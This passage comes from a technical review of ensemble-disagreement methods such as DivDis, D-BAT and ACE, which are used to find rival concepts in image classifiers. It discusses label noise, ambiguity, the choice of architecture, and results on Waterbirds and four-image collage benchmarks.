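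How much the heads can reduce the penalty by disagreeing depends on the method. With D-BAT, disagreement makes no difference if the first model gives each label of a scrawl a probability of exactly 0.5, because the penalty is then 0.69 whatever the second model predicts. But suppose the first model has memorised some noise and gives one label 0.9. If such scrawls are equally common in the source and target data and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the second model's combined loss is lowest when it gives that label 0.46, so the two models predict different classes. On a clear image that the first model classifies with certainty, the same weight lowers the second model's probability for the correct label only to 0.91, so the models still agree.

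ACE is more prone to this mistake. If both heads are unsure about a scrawled digit, ACE would select it before almost any clear image, just as it would select a blurred image.

### Ambiguous digits and ambiguous photographs

The best evidence for the split comes from Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They created handwritten digits with several plausible labels and used them in an active learning experiment. Each network started with 20 clean digits and chose five more at a time, up to a total of 300, from a pool of 1,000 clean and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A network learns little from labels on ambiguous digits, so a good method should select the few clean ones.

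A single network that chose the highest-entropy digits for labelling never exceeded 50 percent accuracy on test images. Mukhoti and colleagues propose measuring how densely the training images fill the region around a new image in the network's internal features. This method reached 70 percent with 240 labelled digits. An ensemble of three networks that chose by mutual information also avoided the ambiguous digits, while choosing by total entropy worked less well. The choice of score mattered less when the pool held only clean digits, so benchmarks without ambiguous images can hide the problem. With the clean pool, the ensemble needed 155 labels to reach 90 percent accuracy using mutual information and 185 using total entropy.

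These networks were trained independently, without a disagreement loss. Revealing the vehicle concept requires that loss, because independent networks would all classify by the digit. But heads trained with it are not a sample of what ordinary training would learn, and the mutual information includes differences the loss produced, so the success with ambiguous digits may not carry over.

Even without a disagreement loss, the split works less well on photographs. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 ways of estimating uncertainty and applied the split to the twelve that produce a range of predictions for each image. They ranked the images by both average entropy and mutual information, then compared the rankings. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.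 On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve, so on both datasets the two halves of the split were mostly measuring the same thing.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones and networks therefore learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate detector of unfamiliar images, and the correlation was only 0.15. This suggests that the problem comes from the split rather than the photographs. The separate detector had an advantage, though, because it alone had trained on the type and severity of image corruption used in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruption became more severe.

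Mucsányi and colleagues measured ambiguity directly by using the spread of labels from several human annotators. For almost every method, the rank correlation with this spread was between 0.37 and 0.46. They also tested heads that share most of a network, the design closest to DivDis. With the scores from the split, these heads detected corrupted images no better than a single ordinary network, although other ways of combining the same predictions did well.

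The results for digits and photographs are compatible because the datasets differ. Mukhoti and colleagues made their ambiguous digits on purpose and kept them separate from the clean ones. Photographs vary in how ambiguous they are, and the more ambiguous ones probably often show unusual objects or viewpoints. Real source data for an ambiguity detector will usually be more like the photographs.

### Mathematical objections to the split

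*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarizes several objections to mutual information as a measure of missing knowledge. One is that its value changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Heads at 0.3 and 0.7 have a mutual information of 0.08, while heads at 0.6 and 1.0 have 0.16. The paper uses variance instead because it is 0.04 in both cases. It also cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty become nearly random when the data is substantially ambiguous.

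Another objection is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 0.19 when a very large number of heads spread their predictions evenly from 0 to 1, but 0.69 when half output 0 and half output 1. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that such requirements are constraints on the loss used to evaluate predictions, and questions whether the even spread should count as more uncertain. The reply is convincing for detecting rival concepts, because two concepts would produce two confident groups of heads that contradict each other, and a detector should give that pattern the higher score.

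A limit on the range of mutual information is more damaging. Average entropy and mutual information add up to the total entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, so mutual information must be small when each head is very uncertain. Suppose a photograph of a 0 above a truck is so blurred that the digit head gives label 0 a probability of only 0.7 and the vehicle head gives it 0.3. The mutual information is 0.08, less than the 0.10 for a scrawl above a clear car. Ambiguity can therefore hide a real conflict as well as be mistaken for one. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies which values are possible for a given number of predictions and classes. It connects these limits to a known problem in which mutual information shrinks as networks grow, even when training data are scarce.

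*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that mutual information is inconsistent with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. For example, more source images of the same kind would never remove the disagreement between a digit head and a vehicle head.

One remedy is to give ambiguity its own training signal. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trains a separate output on how much human labels varied. The output's correlation with human disagreement stayed at about 0.78 however many other heads the model had, and disagreement between those heads could not replace it. This method requires several human labels per example. A less demanding check is to add noise deliberately. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a test that replaces 10 to 50 percent of the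 training labels at random, then measures how much the epistemic (disagreement) score on clean test images rises relative to the aleatoric (ambiguity) score. By the paper's threshold, contamination is substantial if the epistemic score rises by more than about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the aleatoric score. A user could run this test on a disagreement-based detector without knowing any rival concept.

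### Labels wasted on questions that models cannot learn

DivDis asks a person to label disputed inputs to choose a head, and noisy inputs can use up those labels. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found a similar waste in active learning. They tested eight ways of choosing examples, with five models and four sets of questions about photographs. One of them, BALD, picks the examples with the highest mutual information between predictions made with different parts of the network switched off. Each model started with 5 to 50 percent of the available questions and added 10 percent at a time. Overall, no method beat choosing questions at random, and some did worse.

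Karamcheti and colleagues traced the failure to groups of questions that the methods tended to select but the models could not learn to answer. Some of these questions have several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" Others have a definite answer, but finding it requires reading text in the photograph or knowing what a symbol stands for. Removing these questions from the pool made the methods more efficient.

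The models cannot answer the questions about text and symbols, so they have to guess and may guess differently, even though the questions are unambiguous and correctly labelled. If a DivDis user labels such a question, or a scrawl, the label favours one head by luck. The evidence is indirect, because Karamcheti and colleagues trained models on the new labels instead of using them to choose between heads, and their data contained no known pair of rival concepts.

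### Exceptions that act as noise for the rival concept

Correct labels can act as noise too. Waterbirds is a collection of photographs in which the task is to tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, but 240 of the 4,795 training photographs, or 5 percent, are exceptions. Every label is correct for the bird, but those 5 percent would be wrong if the intended concept were the background.

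A head that relies only on the background therefore has a higher loss on the source data than one that relies on the bird. If the exceptions are equally common against both backgrounds, the lowest average loss the background head can reach is 0.20 nats, which it gets by giving the usual label a probability of 0.95. The bird head can get close to zero. The background head can lower its loss further by memorising the exceptions or by relying partly on the bird, but relying partly on the bird makes it a blend of the two concepts.

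A detector may be unable to tell such exceptions from labelling mistakes. If someone meant to label the background but mislabelled 5 percent of the photographs at random, the background rule would also be wrong for 5 percent of them. But random mistakes would not line up with the bird, whereas all 240 exceptions do. A network that can recognise birds could pick up this pattern, but one that memorises individual photographs would fit the labels equally well without picking it up.

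Daniels and colleagues trained ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on the original Waterbirds data in two ways. With a single label, both heads learned from the bird labels. With separate labels, one head learned from the bird labels and the other from the background labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and "worst group" is the bird accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

| Method | Bird, single label | Background, single label | Worst group, single label | Bird, separate labels | Background, separate labels | Worst group, separate labels |
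|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 54.3 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 75.6 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 66.9 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 | 89.6 | 91.8 | 50.3 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 | – | – | – |

The single label reduced D-BAT's accuracy the most. Its bird accuracy was 60.2 percent, far below that of ordinary training, and rose to 89.6 percent with separate labels. Daniels and colleagues think the first head learned a cleaner background concept from the separate labels, one that contradicts the bird concept more strongly on the target images.

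The size of the recovery is uncertain, however, because the figure of 60.2 came with a spread of ±19.4 points, so the runs must have differed greatly. Daniels and colleagues also chose the D-BAT models by their accuracy on held-out source images, but chose the other models by total validation loss. Even after the recovery, D-BAT's accuracy on the worst group was no better than that of ordinary training.

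For ACE and DivDis, separate labels hardly changed the bird accuracy, but the background accuracy rose by about 16 points for ACE with the low bound and by almost 20 for DivDis. In these cases the exceptions had mainly damaged the rival concept. That matters little if the goal is only a good bird classifier, but it is harder to work out what the other head has learned when that head is wrong about the background in more than a quarter of the photographs. The damage isn't inevitable, since ACE with the high bound reached 90.7 percent on the background from bird labels alone. Perhaps its stronger pressure to disagree outweighed the few exceptions.

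Separate labels help diagnose the problem but do not solve it for a detector, because only someone who already knows the rival concept can supply them. Concept labels are also often noisy, as Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) point out in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They study networks that first detect named concepts and then classify from them, and they apply the entropy split to each concept separately. When they gave the concept labels less and less weight in training on pictures of coloured shapes, the networks stayed almost perfect at the final task while their agreement with the true concepts fell to chance. High task accuracy is thus weak evidence that a head has learned the intended concept.

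An experiment by Lee and colleagues partly answers the worry about noise. They returned to their points in a plane and added noise to the horizontal coordinate of the labelled points. The intended vertical boundary now misclassified some of these points, while the horizontal boundary was easier to learn. One DivDis head still found the vertical boundary, so an ensemble can include a concept even if it fits the labels less well than its rival.

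This shows that DivDis can find a concept despite noise, but not whether noise causes false alarms, because Lee and colleagues examined the boundaries and not how often the heads disagreed about noisy points. Two coordinates also give the heads far fewer ways to memorise or blend than a photograph does. On Waterbirds, the background accuracy of 72.9 percent suggests that DivDis performs noticeably worse when the source labels contradict one of the concepts.

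### Training models to disagree on hard examples

The exceptions in Waterbirds are also useful, since they are images on which the concepts conflict and they are already in the training data. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, propose a method that needs no separate target set. It trains the models to disagree on hard training examples. Each example n has the weight

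αₙ = Lₙ / L̄²,

where Lₙ is the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction on the given label and L̄ is the average of this loss over the batch. Early in training every loss is high, so dividing by L̄² keeps the weights small until the ensemble has become more reliable. The method multiplies a version of D-BAT's penalty by this weight and applies it to one random pair of models per batch. This makes it fast enough for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet.

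High loss does not show why an example is hard. If the models are evenly split over a scrawled digit, its loss is 0.69. Suppose they classify by the digit and give label 1 a probability of 0.01 when the digit is a clear 0. A clear 0 above a car, mislabelled 1, then has a loss of 4.61 and gets 6.6 times the weight of the scrawl. A clear 0 above a truck, correctly labelled 1 for its vehicle, has the same loss, so the method treats a labelling mistake exactly like the exception that would reveal the second concept.

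Rubinstein and colleagues describe the images that caused the most disagreement as "indeed ambiguous". One shows a cowboy hat in the style of a comic book, so "comic book" would also be a valid label. They give only five examples, all from a separate test collection, so readers cannot see which training images had the highest weights. They also did not check those training images for wrong labels.

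Wrong labels may be common enough to matter. *Consensus vs. Controversy* compares 12 image classifiers on 50,000 photographs. It flags 2,271 of them, or 4.5 percent, as possible labelling errors because at least 80 percent of the classifiers confidently agreed on a class other than the given label. These photographs overlapped little with the ones the classifiers disagreed on most, partly because the criterion requires agreement. Some of the flagged photographs are ambiguous or show several objects. Still, images like the flagged ones have a high loss on their given label, so the weighting would single them out and push the models to disagree where they had agreed, perhaps rightly.

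The method can also spread disagreement far beyond the hard examples. Rubinstein and colleagues trained five models on ImageNet and counted how many different answers they gave to each ordinary validation image. With the settings that best detected corrupted photographs, the models gave an average of 5.00 different answers, the highest possible, and the ensemble's accuracy was 1.0 percent. The ensemble could still detect corruption because a finer score, based on the highest probability any model gave each class, was slightly higher on corrupted images. With the settings that best detected unfamiliar classes, the models gave an average of 1.36 different answers and were 82.9 percent accurate, compared with 85.5 percent for independently trained models.

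Mutual information did badly on ensembles trained this way. Its AUC for telling ordinary images from unfamiliar or corrupted ones was between 0.50 and 0.59 on four test collections, while the finer score's AUC was between 0.69 and 0.98. This supports the suspicion that the entropy split loses its usual meaning when a loss forces the models to disagree.

The approach looks better on Waterbirds, where the hard examples include the 240 exceptions. An ensemble of four models reached 80.6 percent on the worst group, compared with 72.0 percent for ordinary training and 78.3 percent for both D-BAT and DivDis when they used the validation images as their target set. When an oracle selected a single model, DivDis was ahead, at 87.2 percent compared with 83.5. If the correlation were complete, the training data would contain no exceptions, and the hardest images left to disagree on would be scrawls,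 labelling mistakes and unusual birds.

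## Networks that cannot find the intended concept in bird photographs

Waterbirds-CC is a version of the Waterbirds photographs with complete correlation between bird type and background in the source data, where water birds appear only on water and land birds only on land. The target set adds birds on the opposite background. A disagreement loss can separate the bird from the background only if at least one head learns to rely on the bird. If every head relies on the background, none has learned the intended concept, and head selection cannot recover it.

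The heads of an ensemble can disagree even when none of them can find the intended concept. Suppose one head responds to blue in the lower half of the picture and another to the absence of trees. Both could fit the source labels, but they would disagree on a photograph of a lake in a forest. The disagreement would seem plausible to a person reviewing that photograph, even though neither head uses the bird.

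Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone does not guarantee a result better than chance. For N target images, where N is a power of two, there are 2N − 1 wrong labellings that match the intended labels, and one another, on at most half of the images. If the intended labels for four images are 0011, three of these wrong labellings are 0101, 0110 and 0000. Heads with these outputs would disagree with one another on at least half of the images, yet none would do better than chance. The proof shows only that such heads exist, not that training would produce them.

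Choosing between wrong heads can also take many labels. Lee and colleagues give a number of random target labels that is enough to pick the best of K heads with probability 1 − δ:

m = 2(log 2K − log δ)/Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error between the two best heads. Take two heads and a 95 percent chance of choosing correctly. If one head makes no errors and the other is wrong half of the time, the formula gives about 35 labels. If their error rates are 45 and 50 percent, it gives about 3,500, and the user ends up with a head that is wrong 45 percent of the time.

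### Three reasons why no head uses the bird

First, the network may be unable to express the concept, just as a single linear layer could not express the flip head from separate features for digit and darkness. This matters mainly for small heads on frozen features, because a large network trained end to end can in principle fit any labeling of any set of photographs.

A second reason is that the pretrained encoder (the layers that turn an image into features) has discarded the concept. If it gives a gull and a crow on the same beach identical features, every head on top of it must give them the same label. Pagliardini and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method with a fixed encoder, where a discarded feature is "effectively lost". In D-BAT, each model has its own trainable encoder.

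Training can also destroy useful features. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, retrained an encoder to map all pictures of one class to one fixed vector and all other pictures to another. The encoder reached 90.2 percent worst-group accuracy on artificial composites like those it had trained on, but its performance fell sharply on real photographs, to 11.7 percent in one case.

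However, it is hard to prove that a network lacks a feature. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted linear models, or probes, to image features to predict where people and animals were in a scene. Features from DINOv3, a recent pretrained network, explained 88 percent of the variance in position, while those from an untrained network explained 17 percent for animals. With a better-tuned penalty, the untrained network reached 66 percent overall, though it still trailed DINOv3 on animals. A probe's failure may therefore reflect how it was fitted as well as what the features contain.

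The third reason is that training never reaches the concept, although the network can express it and the features contain it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain how this happens with a linear head on frozen features. Training tends towards the smallest weights that classify every source example with a fixed margin. Suppose the background feature is +5 for water and −5 for land, and the bird feature is +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds. The head then minimises

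w₁² + w₂², subject to 5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.

The solution is w₁ = 5/26 and w₂ = 1/26. The background contributes 0.96 to the score and the bird 0.04, so the head follows the background whenever they conflict. Every linear head on these features has the same bias. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* similarly warns that heads trained on one frozen encoder with cross-entropy alone can learn similar decision functions even if their weights differ.

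Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the features first, which means rescaling them to equal variance and removing correlations between them. This requires no knowledge of the rival concept, and it made linear heads more robust on standard benchmarks. Their theorem covers data in which the correlation between the intended and rival concepts has exceptions. With 10 percent exceptions and the noise level from their simulation, the intended feature contributes 0.97 to the score and the rival 0.02. As the exceptions disappear, both contributions approach 0.50. Under complete correlation, whitening therefore removes the preference for the background but weights bird and background equally, so the score gives no clear answer when they conflict.

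Computation can also be a barrier. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared exhaustive search with efficient training methods on synthetic data. Exhaustive search stayed close to the best possible result at every sample size, while the efficient methods failed below a critical sample size.

### Ten networks on two sets of photographs

Benoit and colleagues tested how much the choice of network matters for DivDis and D-BAT. They used ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained each from scratch and from several sets of weights pretrained on ImageNet. Some of the pretraining was supervised, using ImageNet's labels, and the rest was self-supervised, using only the images.

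One data set was Waterbirds-CC, with accuracy measured on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. The other was Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object. Its source data were product pictures and clip art, and its target data were ordinary photographs. Every ensemble had two members. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for ordinary training, D-BAT's second model and the better DivDis head.

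| Network and pretraining | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis | Waterbirds-CC, ordinary | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ViT, none | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ResNet50, SwAV (self-supervised) | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| ResNet50, SimCLRv2 (self-supervised) | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 |
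| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 (self-supervised) | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ViT-MAE (self-supervised) | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT-Dino (self-supervised) | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
| ResNet50, supervised, hardened against small pixel changes | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 |
| ResNet50, supervised | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, supervised | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

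The best network beat the second best by 10 to 21 points, depending on the method and data set. Both methods did best with the supervised transformer on Office-Home and with the supervised ResNet50 on Waterbirds-CC. Lee et al. and Pagliardini et al. used the same supervised ResNet50 weights in their papers, so their results on birds may be better than a user would get with another network. Adding more heads to the second-best network did not make it perform as well as the best one.

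Random guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy in every group on Waterbirds-CC, and a perfect background classifier would score zero in the worst group. Only four of the twenty results for D-BAT and DivDis exceed 50 percent. In most of the other cases, even the better DivDis head or D-BAT's second model probably relied on the background for at least one kind of bird.

Office-Home provides less evidence about rival concepts because it has no single known rival and the networks already differ widely under ordinary training. There, D-BAT added only 3.3 points to the supervised transformer's 75.9. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT raised ViT-MAE from 11.9 to 55.5 percent. The same network could learn the intended concept at least partly, so its original failure was due to ordinary training.

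ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which network would do best. ViT-MAE had the highest accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet but never came first in the sweep. It came second for D-BAT on Office-Home and third for D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC, so Benoit and colleagues' statement that it did significantly worse in all cases holds only in comparison with the best network each time. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It found that the usual link between accuracy on familiar data and on new data is often a result of averaging over very different examples, and that the link does not hold within some coherent subsets.

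A low score does not prove that a concept is missing from a network's features. ViT-Dino, which ranked third on ImageNet, reached only 10.3 percent on Office-Home and 11.2 percent on Waterbirds-CC with DivDis, but the same pretrained weights reached 61.6 and 47.6 percent with D-BAT. The network could evidently distinguish the objects in Office-Home, so something in its training with DivDis must have failed.

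The training settings may be part of the explanation. Benoit and colleagues used the same optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001 for every network. They tuned the weight on disagreement and, for D-BAT, the length of training. A learning rate that suits a ResNet50 may not suit every transformer, so a wider search might narrow some of the gaps. It probably would not close them all, since the supervised transformer did very well on Office-Home with the same learning rate.

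### Regular rules that ignore the bird

Benoit and colleagues also varied only the pretraining in another experiment. Starting a ResNet50 from ImageNet weights instead of from scratch raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.3 to 59.1 percent with D-BAT, and from 28.9 to 81.3 percent with DivDis. Because the architecture was the same, the network trained from scratch could express everything the pretrained one could, but it did not learn the bird concept from its starting weights and the data it had.

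They also checked whether the heads had learned regular rules or arbitrary labels. To compute what they call the agreement score, they labelled photographs with a head's predictions, trained two new networks on those labels and counted how often the two networks agreed on further photographs. Random labels on the target images gave a score of 0.55, and the true bird labels gave 0.84.

| Method | Pretraining | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
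|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | none | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT | ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis | none | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis | ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3% |

The heads without pretraining had learned a regular pattern other than the bird, and other networks could learn that pattern from them. These heads had higher agreement scores than the true labels, so a user who trusted the score would prefer the worst heads.

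### An unlabelled set that suits one network but not another

The choice of network also affects which unlabelled images are useful, because it determines which rival concept D-BAT's first model learns. To show this, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled set. They used CIFAR-10 photographs and set the intended label to 1 for aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and to 0 for dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

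Benoit and colleagues compared ResNet18, a smaller convolutional network, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. For each network, they took an artificial way of labelling the photographs that the network learns more easily than the intended one. Atanov and colleagues had found these labellings earlier by automated search. Benoit and colleagues refined them by training each network on the source data and using its predictions to label all other photographs.

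The roughly 12,000 source images are those on which the intended labels and both rival labellings agree, so an MLP trained on them should follow the MLP rival, and a ResNet18 should follow the ResNet rival. The two unlabelled sets, of about 24,000 images each, contain the following combinations.

| Intended label | MLP rival, set A | ResNet rival, set A | MLP rival, set B | ResNet rival, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
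| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In set A, the MLP rival is wrong on every image and the ResNet rival is wrong on half of them. In set B, the ResNet rival is wrong on every image and the MLP rival on half. Set A therefore has a mix rate of 1 for an MLP but 0.5 for a ResNet18, even though the images are the same. D-BAT works best at a mix rate of 1, so it should work better on set A with the MLP and on set B with the ResNet18.

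| Unlabelled set | D-BAT with an MLP | D-BAT with ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| A: conflicts with the MLP rival on every image | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| B: conflicts with the ResNet rival on every image | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The paper uses the symbol ⊥ inconsistently, which can make these results look reversed. One sentence in the main text uses it for a rival that is uncorrelated with the intended labels, but the results table and the appendix use it for a rival that conflicts with those labels on every image. This report uses the second meaning because it fits the mechanism and the reported numbers.

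Repeating the experiment with a vision transformer and ResNet18 gave a weaker version of the same pattern. The transformer scored 76.4 percent with the unlabelled set that suited it and 68.1 percent with the other, while ResNet18 scored 79.0 and 58.1 percent. In the experiment with the MLP, Benoit and colleagues gradually changed one unlabelled set into the other, and accuracy rose steadily for one network and fell for the other.

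Each network did much better with the same source data and other unlabelled images, so the low scores do not show that either network was unable to express the intended concept. The high scores also warrant some caution. Because the test images come from the same distribution as the unlabelled set, a model that reversed the MLP rival's prediction on every image would score 100 percent on set A. The loss on the source labels penalises that shortcut, but test accuracy alone cannot rule it out.

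Benoit and colleagues compare their construction to an adversarial attack, because they built the data with full knowledge of what each network would learn. The construction shows that the best network can change with the unlabelled set, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary photographs. They tested only D-BAT and expect DivDis to depend on the network in a similar way. Since DivDis does best at a mix rate of 0.5 when the labels are balanced, the ranking of the networks might be the reverse of that under D-BAT, with ResNet18 doing better than the MLP on set A.

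### Heads with different architectures

As one remedy, Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each head a different architecture and pretraining. They did not test this, and their own data show how it could fail. Suppose a user trains an MLP and a ResNet18 on the source labels and compares their predictions on set A. If each network follows its own rival, they disagree on half of the images. If the four rows of the table are equally common, each combination of predictions occurs a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is zero, the best possible value for DivDis.

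The networks disagree on half of the images, and on all of these the ResNet18 is right and the MLP is wrong. A user who labelled a few of them would therefore confidently select the ResNet18. On the other half, both networks give the same wrong label, so the user would have no reason to check those images and would keep a classifier that is wrong half of the time.

Using different kinds of network can still help when one suits the intended concept. In the co-training experiment by Jain and colleagues, for example, the outline model could hardly detect hair colour, the rival concept. Two architectures that both learn backgrounds more easily than birds would not have that advantage.

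The other suggestion is a mechanism that chooses a good model automatically. Jiang and Teney (2024) tested a related idea in *OOD-Chameleon*. They trained a selector on data sets with many kinds of shift between training and test conditions. The selector uses the characteristics of a new data set to predict which training algorithms will do well, without training any of them first. It identified good algorithms for synthetic, image and language tasks. This makes automatic selection more plausible, but the selector chooses between training algorithms, and a disagreement method also needs pretrained weights that suit both the intended concept and the unlabelled set.

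Yunis knows of no general solution to simplicity bias. Yunis points out that masking the background would work for cows on grass, but that the equivalent for a task such as language modelling is unclear.

### Newer pretrained models

The networks in the sweep are now old, and stronger pretraining might make the bird easier to find. Zaazou and Thomas tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learn from images paired with text. To see how these models represent a scene, they first pasted objects onto random backgrounds. They compared each combined picture's features with the sum of the object's and background's features, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. With transformers of the size used in the sweep, the similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, and 0.66 for DINOv2, a self-supervised model.

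This suggests that CLIP and SigLIP 2 keep the bird and the background as nearly separate parts of the features, so a linear head can use either one. Without training on the bird labels, both models had a worst-group accuracy of only about 51 percent on Waterbirds.

Zaazou and Thomas then changed the encoder. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the features, so that the average mostly represented the object. They retrained the encoder to produce that average for the object on any background. A linear head on the new features exceeded 90 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even when bird type and background were completely correlated. As few as 50 cut-out objects gave nearly the full benefit. This is strong evidence that an ordinary linear head can classify by the bird when the encoder provides suitable features. However, the method requires someone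 to suspect beforehand that the background is the problem.

Other recent models may not rely on this background. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used Waterbirds to test whether removing background features would help DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer. The models did not seem to pick up the false correlation, so the paper dropped the measure as noisy and uninformative. This appears to conflict with the results for CLIP and SigLIP 2, but the models and tests were different.

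None of these experiments trained heads to disagree. When Daniels and colleagues tested ACE in 2025, they still used a ResNet50 for all their photographs, so their results do not show whether ACE would find the bird more reliably with a newer encoder. If an encoder ignored the background by default, Waterbirds-CC would also be a weak test of the disagreement loss, because an ordinary classifier would already find the intended concept.

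## Four-image collages and the number of candidate concepts

Waterbirds-CC has one known rival concept, so one head for the bird and one for the background would be enough to reveal the ambiguity. Other labels may fit many concepts, and a user who doesn't know the rival concepts can't tell how many heads to train.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the four-image collages that Teney's later work used to test the manifold constraint. Each collage combines a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a garment and a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the task has four known concepts. Each picture shows one of two classes, and in the training data any one picture is enough to predict the label. In each of the four tests, one picture still matches the label and the other three are random. On each test, a group of models gets the score of its best member.

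When only one picture predicted the label in training, a small network reached 99.7 percent accuracy on digits, 89.7 on house numbers, 77.4 on clothing and 68.7 on photographs. When all four pictures predicted it, 32 networks with different random starts all relied on the digit. Even the best of them scored at or near chance on the other three pictures.

### Four heads compared with 16 models

Teney and colleagues train many models together with an early form of the gradient penalty to find the other concepts. For each pair of models and each training image x, the penalty is the dot product of the input gradients, ∇f₁(x) · ∇f₂(x). Lee and colleagues compared this method with DivDis, which averages the mutual information over all pairs of heads when there are more than two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

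| Method | Parameters | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit (one predictive picture) | – | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 27,152 | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 54,304 | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models, shared weights | 3,904 | 99.7 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Gradient penalty, 32 models, shared weights | 4,448 | 99.6 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
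| DivDis, 2 heads | 3,428 | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 3,496 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |

Four DivDis heads averaged 73.5 percent over the four tests, about the same as 8 or 16 separate models. Each extra DivDis head adds only 34 parameters because the heads share everything but the last layer, while each extra model adds 3,394.

The comparison is slightly uneven because DivDis had an unlabelled target set of randomly combined collages, while the gradient penalty used only labelled collages. The result also depends on the implementation. When Lee and colleagues reran the gradient penalty with their own code, 16 models averaged 78.2 percent, nearly five percentage points more than four DivDis heads.

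DivDis's four heads achieved only 18 percent of the possible gain over chance on the photograph, compared with 63 percent on the house number and 59 percent on the clothing. Training more models with the gradient penalty helped, but only up to a point. Teney and colleagues reached 61.1 percent on the photograph with 32 models and 61.7 percent with 96. Even in large groups, more of the models relied on the digit or the clothing than on the harder pictures.

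With two heads, the DivDis scores also suggest that one head blends features. All four tests use randomly combined collages and differ only in which picture determines the correct label. A head that follows the digit on 98.1 percent of the collages can match the house number on at most about 52 percent. The other head must have produced both the 66.5 percent score on house numbers and the 62.5 percent score on clothing, so it relies partly on each. Teney and colleagues warn that training too few models can combine several features in one model, and that training too many can split a single concept between models. Lee and colleagues call it crucial to use the correct number of heads, which they knew to be four here.

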